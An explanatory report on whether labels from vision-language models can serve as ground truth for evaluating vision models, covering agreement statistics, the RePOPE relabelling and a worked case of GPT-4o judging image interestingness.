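# Model-generated labels as ground truth for evaluating vision models

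## What it means to treat a model's labels as ground truth

A vision model takes in images and returns information about them, such as a category, a score, a caption or the answer to a question. Researchers evaluate it by running it on images that already have answers, called reference labels, and counting how often its answers match. Researchers who call these labels "ground truth" are claiming that they are correct, so every mismatch counts as the model's mistake.

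For a long time people supplied these labels, but researchers now often use a vision-language model (VLM), a large language model that takes images as well as text. In this report, the VLM is the labelling model (often called a "judge" in the literature), its labels are model labels, and the model under test is the scored model.

POPE is a simple, common test of whether VLMs report objects that are not there. It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, an image collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, and asks six questions about each photograph in the form "Is there a laptop in the image?". According to the MSCOCO labels, the correct answer is yes to three of the questions and no to the other three. A script compares the model's answers with the labels and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that were correct with the share of the true yes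 answers that it found.

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on each answer. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. They then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions, and rescored the same answers from 17 models. The model that had ranked first on mean F1 fell to tenth, and the one in twelfth place rose to second. The original labels were human answers to questions as simple as whether a photograph contains a laptop.

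### Grading outputs and labelling images

Evaluations of vision models use model-generated labels in two ways. In grading, a labelling model scores open-ended output from the model being evaluated, such as a caption or a generated picture, which no script can match against a stored answer. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), for example, a VLM and human raters both scored generated images on four criteria, including relevance to the prompt and visible flaws. In attribute labelling, a VLM records a property of each existing image, and the records can then serve as reference labels for any number of models being evaluated. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) uses VLMs to mark personal details visible in photographs, and *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick the more interesting of two images.

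A survey of work on text, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), makes much the same distinction between models as evaluators and models as annotators. It covers only evaluators, on the grounds that an evaluator's reliability directly affects the conclusions about some other system, whereas annotation is closer to ordinary labelling. That is reasonable unless the annotations are used as the reference for scoring other models, in which case a bad attribute label distorts the result just as a bad grade does.

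Errors in grading and errors in attribute labels arise differently. A grader sees the scored model's output, so length, style and other features that have little to do with quality can affect its marks. An attribute label is fixed before any scored model answers, so the answers can't affect it, but a mistake in the label stays in the reference for every model tested against it.

### Checkable and subjective attributes

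Some questions about an image have an answer that anyone can check. *SenseBench* (Zhong, An and colleagues, 2026) tests how well VLMs recognise defects in satellite and aerial images. For most of the defects, the researchers took clean images, added damage such as haze, stripe noise or missing tiles, and recorded its type and severity. The answer to "What type of distortion is present?" is therefore known. Human perception matters only for details such as the threshold above which a defect counts as visible.

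Subjective attributes such as beauty, interest and perceived safety exist only in viewers' responses, so the reference for them has to be some summary of those responses. *Undertone* (2026), which deals with the aesthetics of photographs, uses the crowd's mean rating. That mean describes a particular pool of raters, and a different pool could produce a different mean without either being wrong.

The two kinds differ in what a researcher can do about a disagreement. The study of private attributes compared VLM labels with human ones and found mismatches on age group, gender and hair colour. The researchers suspected that the annotators had left these out, so they checked whether the same annotators had marked other traits of the person in the same photograph, such as eye colour or a complete face. If they had, the VLM was probably right. Looking at the photograph again can't settle a disagreement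 about beauty. A researcher can only ask more people, and has to decide which people to ask.

Many attributes fall in between. Neuhaus and Hein set aside whether a teddy bear is a "bear", since the answer depends on a definition that MSCOCO's annotators had not applied consistently. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, used VLMs to label the cultural values that a generated picture conveys, e.g., whether a classroom scene expresses equality or hierarchy. They had the VLMs verify checkable details, such as a teacher leaning towards a pupil, separately from interpretations, such as that leaning expresses equality.

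### Why the human ratings are missing

The main reason to use a model's labels is to save labour. SenseBench also asks models for written reports on image defects, and Zhong and colleagues estimated what it would take for people to grade them. With more than 20 models, 1,200 questions per model and three scores per answer, people would have had to give nearly 100,000 scores, including repeated and invalid runs. At one minute per score, that is about 1,667 hours, most of a working year for one person. Zhong and colleagues paid their annotators 60 RMB an hour, so grading would have cost around 100,000 RMB. Each further model would add 3,600 scores, or 60 hours.

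The estimate covers grading outputs, which is more expensive than rating images because it must be repeated for every model. Images need rating only once, but for a subjective attribute each image needs several raters, and outside a few well-studied properties such as photographic beauty there is often no existing set of ratings to start from. By comparison, in *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang and Lin spent around 150 US dollars on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM, in an experiment that labelled 9,818 text–image pairs.

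In the end, Zhong and colleagues used Prometheus, an open-source language model built for evaluation, to grade the reports. It compared each report with a reference report, without using the image. GPT-5.2 drafted the reference reports, and people then checked and corrected them.

### Reliability and validity

Whether model-generated labels deserve trust depends on their reliability and their validity, which the social sciences have long treated as separate questions. Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same answer. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users think it captures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on language models as judges of text, connects reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Repeating a measurement exposes random error but not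 systematic error, which is the same each time.

Labels can be perfectly repeatable and wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the extreme example of a judge that compares two answers and always prefers whichever comes first. It returns the same verdicts on every run, but they have nothing to do with the answers. The paper reports tests of language models on pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair shown in both orders so that an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Two widely used models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strayed from the even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. The runs used temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so their high repeatability is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

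*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a stricter test, again on text. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change it when a small edit alters that quality. Seven judges scored 0.945 for stability under harmless edits but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that mattered. They would have passed a check for consistency alone. The same two conditions apply to images. A rating of how safe a street looks should stay the same after a slight crop, and should change when someone edits out the street lights.

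Validity is harder to show than reliability, particularly for a subjective attribute. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to using language models as judges, considers a measurement valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in terms of the concept it is supposed to assess. Researchers mostly offer agreement with human ratings as evidence. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this evidence is only as good as the ratings, which in text evaluation have often been based on vague instructions and shifting definitions. Agreement is still the main evidence available, and the results depend a good deal on how it is measured.

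### Three ways to count agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who both use one label most of the time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is how often the two raters would match by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement equals what chance would give.

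Suppose a person and a VLM each sort 1,000 images into "interesting" and "not interesting". Each labels 95% of the images "interesting", and they agree on 93%.

| | VLM: interesting | VLM: not interesting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: interesting | 915 | 35 | 950 |
| Person: not interesting | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

By chance, both would label 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the images "interesting" and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% "not interesting", so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. It is so low because, as the table shows, the VLM picked out only 15 of the 50 images that the person found uninteresting. A program that labeled every image "interesting" would agree with the person on 95% of them, compared with 93% for the VLM, but its kappa would be 0.

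Kappa has its own weakness on such lopsided data, where small changes in agreement shift it a lot. In the example, it would be 0.05 with 91% agreement and 0.47 with 95%. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports ratings with 78.6% exact agreement, all within one point of each other, and a kappa of −0.11. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Lyu and colleagues' VLM procedure had 84.2% agreement with human reviewers on 60 images and a kappa of 0.65. No fixed rule converts percent agreement into kappa, so readers can't work out kappa from a paper that gives only the percentage.

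Correcting for chance can lower agreement considerably. For image outputs, *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) found that a labelling model and human annotators agreed on 66.5% of judgements, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, was only 0.28. The outputs that the model passed and people failed came mostly from tasks that involved editing an existing image or video, where the result had not stayed true to the original. On a standard set of chatbot comparisons, Norman and colleagues found raw agreement at least 33 points above kappa for all 21 models, and 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap is probably due to how ties were counted, since their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties and their kappa apparently does not.

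Rank correlation compares how two sets of labels order the same items, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version correlates the rank positions. Kendall's takes every pair of items and subtracts the share that the two lists order differently from the share that they order alike. Because only order counts, a VLM that scores every image one point too high can still have a perfect rank correlation with people. In ImagenWorld, the VLM's Spearman correlation with people ran from 0.57 to 0.70 depending on the criterion, close to that between one person and another, but the VLM was too generous in scoring visible flaws such as unreadable text and garbled layouts.

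A rank correlation also depends on what is being ranked. Undertone's panel of VLMs reached a Spearman correlation of 0.835 with the crowd across 3,000 photographs, so the items ranked were images. Yang and Lin instead ranked 16 image-search systems, once using human relevance labels and once using GPT-4V's. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.4, so about 70% of the pairs of systems came out in the same order. On a second measure of search quality the correlation was 0.5, compared with 0.9 in earlier research that used two sets of human judgements. Agreement on individual labels was low, with a kappa of 0.08. The two sets of labels matched on 45% of the text-image pairs, compared with 40% expected by chance. Of the 830 pairs that people had marked as relevant, GPT-4V marked 227 as relevant and another 227 as not relevant at all.

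That experiment dates from January 2024 and newer models may well do better, but the difference between its two results can arise with them too. Errors on single images partly cancel when averaged over thousands of images, so labels too unreliable to use for any one image may still put some systems in roughly the right order. Kappa is therefore the relevant measure for filtering a photo collection, while the rank correlation between models is the relevant one for deciding only which of two models is better.

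Researchers draw different conclusions from figures like these. Some consider model labels good enough because they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Others argue that model labels cannot be ground truth for a subjective attribute, because the truth is how people respond and a model's label is at best a prediction of that. Still others accept model labels once they have been calibrated against a sample of human ratings.

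## A worked case: GPT-4o as the reference for which images are interesting

*Visual Interestingness Decoded*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2025, measures most of what these groups disagree about. Fitim Abdullahu and Helmut Grabner asked GPT-4o and paid online workers which photographs were interesting, then scored a range of other models against each set of answers. The experiment covers one attribute and mostly one labelling model. But people and GPT-4o labelled the same images, so the results show what the researchers would have concluded from GPT-4o's labels alone.

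The photographs come from *Commonly Interesting Images* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2024), which collected 504,241 pictures that 2,337 Flickr users had marked as favourites. Abdullahu and Grabner sorted the pictures into types and scored each type by the share of users who had marked at least one picture of that type as a favourite. Landscapes and sunsets scored about 0.65, and Star Wars figurines scored 0.14. The new experiment used 1,000 of these pictures, spread evenly over the range of scores.

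Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered each question for one US cent each. GPT-4o also answered each question five times, and the majority answer on each side became the label. A human label counted as a consensus when at least four of the five workers agreed. Workers were asked what was interesting "to you", but GPT-4o's prompt left out those two words. People therefore reported their own taste while GPT-4o gave a general judgment, which may explain some of the disagreement.

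### Nearly every image is interesting

The researchers first showed one image at a time and asked whether it was interesting, yes or no. The workers reached a consensus on 91.9% of the images, and 99.9% of those consensus answers were yes. GPT-4o gave the same answer at least four times out of five on 93.9% of the images, and 95.3% of those answers were yes. Its label matched the workers' on 92.9% of all images.

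On the images where the workers agreed with one another, a program that always answered yes would have matched them 99.9% of the time, against 93.6% for GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 3.2, which answered yes to almost every image, agreed with the workers more often than GPT-4o did, at 97.1% overall. DeepSeek-VL2, which answered no most often, had the lowest agreement, 75.3%.

The researchers' explanation is that people and models both look for something interesting when asked to, then make up a story to support their answer. The choice of photographs must have contributed too, since every picture in the set had at least one like on Flickr.

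### The order test

Comparisons make it harder for a rater to call every image interesting. The researchers put each image into five random pairs, 2,500 pairs in all, and asked which image was more interesting. GPT-4o saw every pair twice, with the images swapped the second time. In 1,599 pairs (64%), it chose the same image both times. In the other 901, it chose whichever image came second.

Repeating the question would not have exposed GPT-4o's preference for one position. Its answers to the pairs were consistent over five runs in 95.5% of cases, and the paper's supplement shows a pair for which it picked the second image all five times. Norman and colleagues found the same combination of consistent answers and a preference for one position in language models that judge text.

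The researchers dropped the 901 pairs, so the results that follow describe only the remaining 1,599. Anyone who needs a label for every pair can't do this. If the images appear in random order, the labels for those 901 pairs are also random and would match the workers' majority about half the time. Agreement with people over all 2,500 pairs would then be about 60%, compared with 66.2% on the pairs the researchers kept.

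The researchers dropped Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2 at this stage. Llama accepted only one image at a time, so the researchers joined the two pictures into one, and the model sometimes picked the first picture but gave reasons that fitted the second. DeepSeek-VL2 accepted two images but had similar trouble matching its explanations to them.

### Agreement with people

GPT-4o agreed with the workers' majority on 66.2% of pairs. Guessing would agree on 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.32. Agreement was 73.8% (a kappa of about 0.48) on the pairs where the workers reached a consensus and 56.5% (about 0.13) on the rest.

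The workers account for part of the shortfall. They reached a consensus on only 56.3% of pairs, and five people choosing at random would reach one on 37.5%. For many pairs, the workers can't have had much of a shared preference for GPT-4o to match, and the label depended on which five of them happened to answer. The paper doesn't report how often one worker agreed with the majority of the others, so we can't tell whether 66.2% is close to the best a single rater could do. Low pay may also have affected the quality of the answers. At one cent each, the 12,500 answers about pairs cost 125 US dollars before fees, and many of the workers' reasons were only a word or two, such as "NEAT" or "Thinking".

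GPT-4o disagreed with people more on some kinds of photographs than on others. The researchers had GPT-4o describe each image, grouped the descriptions by similarity, and compared human and GPT-4o labels within each group. Agreement was 94% for trains and railway tracks and 82% for birds and flowers on branches, but 47% and 40% for two groups of pictures showing people on stage, often with guitars. Models trained on GPT-4o's labels ranked the stage pictures much higher than models trained on people's labels did, and ranked one group of flower pictures much lower. Random mistakes tend to cancel over many images, but a consistent bias toward stage performers raises the score of any evaluated model that shares it.

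### Eight personas and 116 pairs

Since people differ in what interests them, the researchers also gave GPT-4o personas, telling it that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, aged 25 to 34 or 45 to 54. They ran all eight combinations on 500 random pairs and removed every pair that showed the order error, which left 116. GPT-4o gave the same answer for every persona on each of these pairs, and the researchers concluded that its responses do not depend on the demographics they tested.

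The filter makes that conclusion doubtful. Without a persona, GPT-4o had been consistent on 64% of pairs, which would be about 320 out of 500. If the personas had changed no answers, about that many pairs should have passed the filter. About 200 fewer did, so the personas probably did change answers, perhaps only by strengthening GPT-4o's bias toward the second image. The filter kept only pairs in which one image won in both orders under all eight descriptions, and a persona is least likely to matter on those pairs.

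The personas did affect GPT-4o's choices between stereotyped pictures. It chose a blue car when given a male persona and a pink flower when given a female one. The researchers interpreted this as prejudice. They did not compare any persona's choices with those of real viewers who fitted the description.

### A different winner

Researchers mostly want reference labels to find out which of several models is best, so the most important result is what happens to that ranking when the labels change. The study compared seven methods of predicting which image in a pair is more interesting. Each method scores both images and picks the one with the higher score.

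Two of the seven are serious candidates. The "commonly interesting" model comes from the researchers' 2024 project and predicts how widely an image's type appeals to Flickr users. It uses features from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The other is an aesthetic model from Google, described in *VILA* (Ke, Ye and colleagues, 2023). They trained it on 650 million web images with text, then on users' comments on photographs, and adapted it for scoring with people's aesthetic ratings. The remaining five are a model that predicts how memorable an image is, a method that compares each image with GPT-4o's descriptions of interesting images, and Flickr's counts of views, favourites and comments.

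The comparison uses only pairs on which the workers had reached a consensus, about 900 if the 56.3% refers to the 1,599 pairs kept.

| Source of the choice | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | – |
| "Commonly interesting" model | 69.6% | 67.6% |
| Aesthetic model | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| Number of comments | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| Number of favourites | 66.4% | 74.0% |
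| Number of views | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o's descriptions | 60.3% | 60.9% |
| Memorability model | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| People | – | 73.8% |

The "commonly interesting" model ranks first of the seven against the human labels but fourth against GPT-4o's labels, where the aesthetic model ranks first.

On human labels, the "commonly interesting" model leads by only 1.3 points, or about 12 of roughly 900 pairs. Chance could produce a gap that small, and the test images came from the collection used to build that model, which may have helped it. It is safer to call the two models level. On GPT-4o's labels, the aesthetic model leads by 7.5 points, or nearly 70 pairs, which is too many to attribute to chance. A researcher with only GPT-4o's labels would therefore have concluded that the aesthetic model was clearly better, although the two models nearly tie on human labels.

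The bottom row is just as awkward, because treating GPT-4o's labels as ground truth implies that the number of comments on a photograph predicts interest about as well as asking five people does.

The likely reason is that GPT-4o and the aesthetic model respond to similar features. GPT-4o's explanations often mention vivid colours and striking design, which also earn praise on photography sites. The researchers suggest that its pre-training may explain why it agrees so well with the Flickr counts. Whatever its cause, the overlap raises the aesthetic model's score without making it better at predicting which images people find interesting.

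### Training a ranker on each set of labels

Reference labels also serve as training data. The researchers used the pairs to train a small ranking model for each source of labels, consisting of a single layer on top of CLIP's features. They trained on half the data and tested on the other half, repeating this 50 times with different splits.

| Ranker trained on | Tested on people's labels | Tested on GPT-4o's labels |
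|---|---|---|
| People's labels | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 73.4% | 84.8% |

The ranker trained on GPT-4o's labels agrees with GPT-4o on 84.8% of pairs and with people on 73.4%. Someone who tested it only against GPT-4o's labels would overstate its accuracy on human labels by more than 11 points. The 84.8% is higher than the 77.5% that the human-trained ranker reaches on human labels, but only because GPT-4o's choices are easier to predict from CLIP's features than people's are. The two rankers' orderings of the test images had a Spearman correlation of 0.59.

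The order of the aesthetic model and the "commonly interesting" model also reverses here when GPT-4o's labels replace people's. Rankers trained on the aesthetic model's choices score 69.0% on people's labels and 73.6% on GPT-4o's, while those trained on the "commonly interesting" model's choices score 69.6% and 69.1%. The spread between splits is about 3.5 points, so this reversal adds little to the evidence from the direct comparison.

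The supplement repeats the work on frames from film trailers, where the gap is much wider. GPT-4o agreed with people on 60.1% of pairs. The ranker trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 78.7% on those labels and 59.2% on people's. The ranker trained on people's labels scored only 59.3% on people's labels, so the frames seem to have been hard for everyone. This time the aesthetic model led the other scored models on both sets of labels, but its margin over the memorability model was 5.5 points on people's labels and 17.4 on GPT-4o's.

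### What the researchers conclude

The researchers advise against using GPT-4o to rate single images, because it labels nearly all of them interesting. They are more optimistic about using it to compare pairs. GPT-4o predicted people's choices better than any earlier method they tried, with 73.8% against 69.6% for the next best. They see a use for it in large studies and in training smaller models.

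GPT-4o is the best available predictor of people's choices, but that doesn't make it a suitable reference for evaluating the other predictors, and the change of winner is evidence against using it as one. The 73.8% also excludes pairs on which GPT-4o chose according to the order of the images and pairs on which the workers were divided, together almost two-thirds of the original 2,500. The data can't show how well the labels would work for other kinds of photograph or another rater pool, and the researchers call for work beyond Flickr and on demographic differences.

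Both of them also worked on a follow-up that uses a human reference. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Analyses of Visual Interestingness in Multimodal Transformers*, Immertreu, Abdullahu and colleagues (2026) predicted the Flickr-based score from the internal features of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, with a correlation of 0.776. They consider that score too coarse because it gives a mediocre snapshot of a landscape the same value as a professional photograph of one, and they want direct human judgements of individual images next.

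Nobody can repeat the original experiment exactly any more. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the closing date for Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers. OpenAI also plans a 14 January 2027 shutdown for the version of GPT-4o that produced the labels. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its order error and its judgements of which photographs are interesting may not carry over to its successors. Later sections report results for newer models.

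## The case that model labels are good enough

In Abdullahu and Grabner's experiment, GPT-4o looks like a poor substitute for people, but the workers often disagreed with one another too. Researchers who defend model labels start from that disagreement. A subjective attribute has no perfect reference, so they compare the VLM with another person doing the same job. If both come equally close to a group of raters, they argue, a researcher loses nothing by using the VLM and gains cheap labels that anyone can reproduce with the same instructions.

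The best evidence on images comes from benchmarks for image generators, in which VLMs and people grade the same pictures. Most of the criteria are easier to check than whether a photograph is interesting, so the results may overstate how well a VLM can rate a purely subjective attribute.

### As close to people as people are to one another

*ImagenWorld* has the fairest comparison. It covers 14 generators and six tasks, from generating an image from a text prompt to editing one using several reference images. Three annotators and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google VLM, scored each image on the benchmark's four criteria. The researchers correlated each annotator's scores with the mean of the other two, then repeated this with the VLM's scores in place of that annotator's. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

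| Criterion | One person with two others | VLM with two people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Coherence of content | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Visible flaws | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The VLM's labels were closer to those of two annotators than a third annotator's were on every criterion except visible flaws. This was true even for aesthetic quality, the most subjective of the four criteria, although the instructions tied it partly to faults such as overcrowding and inconsistent fonts.

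A VLM can outperform a single annotator here because one person's labels contain mistakes and reflect personal preferences, and a VLM that stays close to the average opinion has less of this noise. Averaging over several people also removes much of it. The result therefore supports replacing one annotator with a VLM, but not necessarily replacing the average of all three.

People rated OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 highest in all six tasks, but in every task the VLM's correlation with people's ratings was lowest, or tied for lowest, on GPT-Image-1's pictures. For pictures made from text alone, the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the other nine generators. Nearly all of GPT-Image-1's pictures earned high marks, which left few differences to rank, and the annotators also agreed with one another less about them.

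*VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar match on a harder task. Image generators had to combine up to seven reference images while following drawn instructions, such as boxes for the layout and arrows for the direction of the light. VLMs scored each picture out of 10 on six criteria, and people rated a random sample of 168 pictures. For the average of the six scores, the Pearson correlation with people (which compares scores rather than ranks) was 0.78 for GPT-5, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.73 for the open model Qwen3-VL. The correlation between people was 0.80.

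With 168 pictures, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.78 is about 0.06 either way, so the sample is too small to distinguish GPT-5 from a person. The generators' average marks also ranged from 3.9 to 7.6, so a grader can get much of its correlation just by telling strong generators from weak ones. That is enough for ranking generators that far apart, but the correlation is a poor guide to how the VLM would rate pictures of similar quality.

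*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists instead of marks. Its cases also involve several reference images. For each case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 30 yes/no questions on matters such as whether the picture follows the instruction, keeps the details of the references and avoids unrequested changes. Five annotators answered 5,924 of these questions about 800 pictures, without knowing which generator had made each picture. Three commercial VLMs agreed with the annotators' majority about 85% of the time, and Qwen3-VL agreed 80% of the time.

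Kappa for the commercial VLMs was only 0.62 to 0.64. Together with the 85% agreement, this implies that chance alone would produce about 59% agreement. The five annotators' agreement with each other was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that handles more than two raters. The two statistics differ slightly but share a scale, and comparing a VLM with a majority should favour the VLM, because a majority is less noisy than a single annotator. A VLM is therefore clearly worse than another person on these questions.

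The contrast between the two benchmarks suggests that a VLM matches human annotators most easily on the attributes they agree on least. In *ImagenWorld*, the VLM beat a third annotator by the most on the two criteria where the annotators' correlations with each other were lowest. Matching a second person may therefore be a low bar for a subjective attribute. Defenders can fairly reply that a researcher who hires one more annotator does no better. Formal replacement tests give this comparison a pass-or-fail result.

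The highest figures come from *GUI-GenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked generators to draw the screens an app would show after a user's action. Four experts rated 100 samples from each of five generators, using the same criteria as the VLMs. The correlation between the experts' average and the VLM scores, calculated separately for each generator, ranged from 0.958 to 0.993, with a mean of 0.97. These correlations do not measure whether VLMs and people would rank the five generators alike, because each covers only one generator.

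Correlations this high are hard to reconcile with the other studies. Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation, so a value of 0.993 requires the experts' average scores to contain almost no random error. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, the scores of any two of the four experts would have had to correlate at about 0.94, compared with 0.80 between people in the study by Oshima and colleagues. Li and colleagues do not report how far their experts agreed, and they caution that scores can correlate without matching. On multi-step tasks, Google's Nano Banana Pro averaged 69 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, 88 with GPT-4o and 92 with Qwen3-VL.

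Cultural values are more subjective than the details of an app screen. Lyu and colleagues' VLM labels for them look as good as a person's by this standard, since their kappa with the human majority was 0.65 and alpha among the reviewers was 0.62. But the three reviewers who saw each picture were accepting or rejecting evidence that the VLMs had proposed, though they could add their own. They also reviewed a second list of evidence, which VLMs had drawn up by another method. The same VLM labels agreed less with the human labels from that second review, so some of the 0.65 probably comes from people and VLMs having worked from the same list.

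### Cost and repeatability

A VLM that grades somewhat worse than a person can still be the better choice if human graders are unaffordable. At about 30 questions per case, grading all 2,390 of Zheng and colleagues' cases for 11 generators takes roughly 780,000 answers, or 3.9 million with five annotators per question. Their human study covered less than 1% of that. For *ImagenWorld*, access to commercial models cost about 1,000 US dollars for both generating and grading images.

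People are also less consistent than their use as the reference suggests. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper about text, points out that raters learn as they go, lose attention and burn out. Hansen also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. If so, some "human" labels come from an unknown model with an unknown prompt.

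A VLM with fixed instructions avoids those problems, though its results still vary. Zheng and colleagues had four generators make pictures for 101 cases and graded the results, repeating the whole process three times. Average scores changed by no more than about three points between runs. Nano Banana Pro came first every time, but ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 was last in two runs and second in the third. Some of the variation comes from differences between the pictures themselves, which would also affect a new round of human grading.

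In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) argue explicitly for doing without human raters. They tested which tools could realistically add fog, rain, snow or darkness to photographs from a car's camera, since engineers need such pictures to test driving systems in rare conditions. They used six tools, two rule-based programs and four generative models, to add each condition to 40 clear-day photographs, producing 960 pictures. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared every picture with its original and accepted it if the new condition looked real and the rest of the scene had stayed the same.

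Ruck and colleagues call the absence of human raters a "principled trade-off". Comparing several tools across conditions and datasets takes thousands of judgements, and developers need a new set every time they change something. VLMs can supply these under a fixed protocol. Earlier studies found that language models agree with human preferences about as well as other people do, while experts often agree only fairly or moderately with one another and can be swayed by what they saw first. Ruck and colleagues therefore treated no single rater as infallible and looked for results that held across three VLMs and a separate numerical check. The check measured how close the edited pictures were to real bad-weather photographs in the feature spaces of CLIP and DINOv3, an image model from Meta.

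Their main conclusion is safe. The VLMs accepted 94.8% of the edits by Alibaba's Qwen tool and 26.3% of those by the better rule-based program, and every generative tool also beat both programs on the numerical check. Human ratings are very unlikely to reverse a gap that wide. Narrower gaps are less reliable. Qwen led Google's Gemini tool by 4.6 points, and in Abdullahu and Grabner's experiment a 7.5-point lead on GPT-4o's labels did not appear in people's labels.

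The argument gives weaker support for skipping human raters in general, because the evidence that VLMs agree with people comes from other tasks. Ruck and colleagues warn that the correlations of 0.72 to 0.94 found for general picture editing may not transfer to weather. Their two methods also disagreed in places, with OpenAI's tool ranked first on the CLIP measure and third by the VLMs. They examined the pictures on which the methods differed most and sided with the VLMs, whose scores better fitted intuitive assessments of quality. This check still relied on human judgement, but without a protocol or a count of raters. They recommend using the scores to rank tools, and list a comparison with human raters as future work.

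### Checks that need no people

Model labels can sometimes be checked against known answers. Ruck and colleagues gave their VLMs 160 real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night, all of which the VLMs should have accepted. They accepted all the night scenes and 99% of the fog, but only 93% of the rain and 92% of the snow. These rates give only a rough ceiling for the edited pictures, because the VLMs judged the real photographs without an original to compare, which is an easier test. This check doesn't work for subjective attributes such as interestingness, because nobody can say in advance which photographs are truly interesting.

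Hansen proposes a test for labels that have no trustworthy reference at all. If a label captures something real about a passage of text, a model that knows only the label and the general type of passage should be able to write something similar. The test runs as follows:

1. A language model labels the passage, for example as "negative".
2. The model then writes 100 new passages from that label and a broad description of the original's subject, length and style.
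3. An embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score τ is the average cosine similarity between the original y and the new passages ŷᵢ: τ = (1/N) Σ cos(y, ŷᵢ), where N is the number of new passages.
4. To find out how high τ should be, the model writes another passage from the same label and computes the same score for it. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores to expect when the label is right by construction. The original label fails if its score falls in the lowest 5% of that range.

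A model could pass by accident, so Hansen adds two conditions. When the model labels its own passages, it must return the label each was written for at least 90% of the time. Passages written for different labels must also be distinguishable, which rules out a model that writes nearly the same passage for every label.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage about economic risks from a bank's annual filing as negative. It relabelled all 100 of its own negative passages as negative, and passages for the other labels were different enough. The label passed with a score of 0.623, just above the threshold of 0.620.

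The test is good at exposing ill-defined scales. The model passed on all five of Hansen's example passages when it sorted text into positive, neutral and negative. With five grades, it labelled two passages "mostly negative", but when it wrote its own "mostly negative" passages, it gave them that label only 5% to 7% of the time. When it labelled writing as clear or vague, perhaps the closest of the attributes to a subjective one, it failed on three of the five passages even with definitions in the prompt. Researchers who ask a VLM to rate beauty from 1 to 5 would benefit from knowing whether it can tell a 3 from a 4.

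Passing is harder to interpret. Hansen also ran the test on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. Where the human raters had all agreed, the model's labels passed for 82% of sentences and matched the human label for 92%. Where the raters had disagreed, the figures were 68% and 65%. Whenever the model's label differed from the human one, people had chosen neutral and the model had mostly chosen positive. About half of those positive labels passed, as did all the negative ones. Hansen takes this as a sign that the model caught implications for share prices that people missed, but the model could equally have a broader idea of "positive" than people do and use it both when labelling and when writing.

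Hansen acknowledges a version of this problem. A model that labelled every positive text negative and every negative text positive, and also swapped the two when writing, would pass all the tests. Hansen considers such perfectly matched errors highly unlikely. A complete swap is unlikely, but a consistent shift in what a label means is much more likely, especially as the same model both labels and writes the texts.

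An image version would need a generator as well as a VLM. If the VLM rated a photograph of a street as unsafe, the generator would draw many streets from that rating and a plain description of the scene, and a program would compare their image features with the photograph's. The VLM would then have to rate the new streets as unsafe, and streets drawn as safe would have to look different.

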